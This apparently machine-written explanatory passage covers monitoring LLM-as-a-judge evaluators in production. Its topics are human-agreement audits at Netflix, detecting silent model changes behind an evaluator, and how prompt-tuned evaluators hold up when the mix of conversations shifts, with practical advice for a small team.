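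Netflix runs larger regular checks on its evaluators of the short messages that explain why it recommends a film or show. Each week it samples about 300 messages, including some that the evaluators rejected, and favours newly added titles (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). At least three people label each message, and the majority decides. Netflix then scores the evaluator and each person against that majority. If the evaluator falls more than two standard deviations below the average person, an alert starts a revision of the evaluator's prompt, and a person must approve the revision.

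Comparing the evaluator with people makes sense because a difficult week lowers everyone's scores. With only three people, though, the limit can be very loose. If they score 95%, 90% and 80%, the evaluator can fall to about 73% without triggering an alert. There were no alerts during the five-week trial, so the automatic revision has never run on live traffic. People still found problems that the agreement figures didn't show. Some messages compared two stand-up comedy specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultures, and others met every criterion but were confusing to read. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the guidelines for both people and evaluators.

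Kong and colleagues also add each week's labels to the data they use to revise the evaluators. A team that does this should test the evaluator on each new batch before using that batch to revise it.

### When an evaluator stops agreeing with people

If the pass rate drops although nobody has changed the summariser, the company that runs the evaluator's model may have updated it without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes regularly rerunning the evaluator on a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. The outputs and labels stay the same, so only a change in the evaluator can change how often it agrees with the labels. In simulated monitoring with real models, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. Rerunning the evaluator on the ticket team's 200 test summaries costs about $0.26 to $4, depending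 on the model.

Frequent checks need a statistical test designed for repeated use. Many teams repeat an ordinary test at the 5% level whenever a new result arrives, and each repeat adds to the risk of a false alarm. In Li's simulations, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's test accumulates evidence in a way that limits the total risk of a false alarm, however often the team checks.

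A fixed set can't reveal evaluator drift, in which an unchanged evaluator agrees less with people because the outputs have changed. Kleinkop and colleagues studied this drift by simulating an evaluator in production. Each simulation was a stream of 500 chatbot turns, and the program received the human score for each turn as soon as the evaluator had graded it. An optimiser revised the evaluator's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of conversations, which changed the pattern of human scores.

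One version of rubric synthesis, which rewrites only the grading instructions, shows how much a tuned prompt can lose. These are median results over three streams, with GPT-5.4-nano as the evaluator:

| Turns | Average error (on a scale of 1 to 5) | Compared with the original, untuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 164 to 214, before the shift | 0.37 | 58% better |
| 215 to 265, just after the shift | 0.66 | 12% worse |
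| 266 to 417, after the next revision | 0.69 | 11% better |
| 418 to 500, after the last revision | 0.52 | 25% better |

The first revision after the shift didn't reduce the error, but the untuned prompt did even worse on those turns. By the end, the tuned prompt was clearly ahead again, though by much less than before.

All 12 combinations of optimiser and evaluator tested lost some of their advantage over the untuned prompt after the shift, but all were still ahead by the end. Some lost much less than others. GEPA followed by a search for demonstrations fell from 51% better to about 20% better. With Gemma 4 as the evaluator, a search for demonstrations alone stayed 32% to 40% better throughout, although it had been one of the weaker methods before the shift. This suggests that some prompts had become too specialised to the earlier conversations, but the experiments don't prove it.

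The researchers also tried revising the prompt whenever the recent average error passed a limit, instead of on a schedule. When they averaged over the last 20 turns and set the limit at 0.4 points, the error over the whole stream was lower than on the schedule, at 0.47 instead of 0.53 for rubric synthesis and 0.49 instead of 0.59 for GEPA. A slower trigger, averaging over 50 turns with a limit of 0.6, did slightly worse than the schedule for rubric synthesis. The 20-turn trigger also revised the prompt more often, so part of its advantage may come from the extra revisions rather than better timing. This comparison covered only one kind of shift and one evaluator.

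The biggest difference from real use is that every turn gets an immediate and accurate human score. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often late, sparse, noisy or disputed. The ticket team gets 25 random labels a week, so it would need two weeks to fill a window of 50. A window of 20 would fill faster but be noisy. The evaluator normally disagrees with the head of support on about 10.5% of production summaries, or about two in 20. If four disagreements in 20 triggered a revision, the rule would trigger one about 15% of the time when nothing was wrong, and would miss a doubling of the disagreement rate more than a third of the time.

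A team with so few labels should investigate an alarm before rewriting the evaluator's prompt. The head of support can label another 50 or 100 random summaries to see whether the problem is real, and the prompt writer can read the disagreements to find its cause. If the team revises the evaluator, it has to rescore the saved summaries from earlier configurations. Otherwise, the next row of the table could show a lower score only because the evaluator became stricter, and the team could conclude that the summariser got worse.
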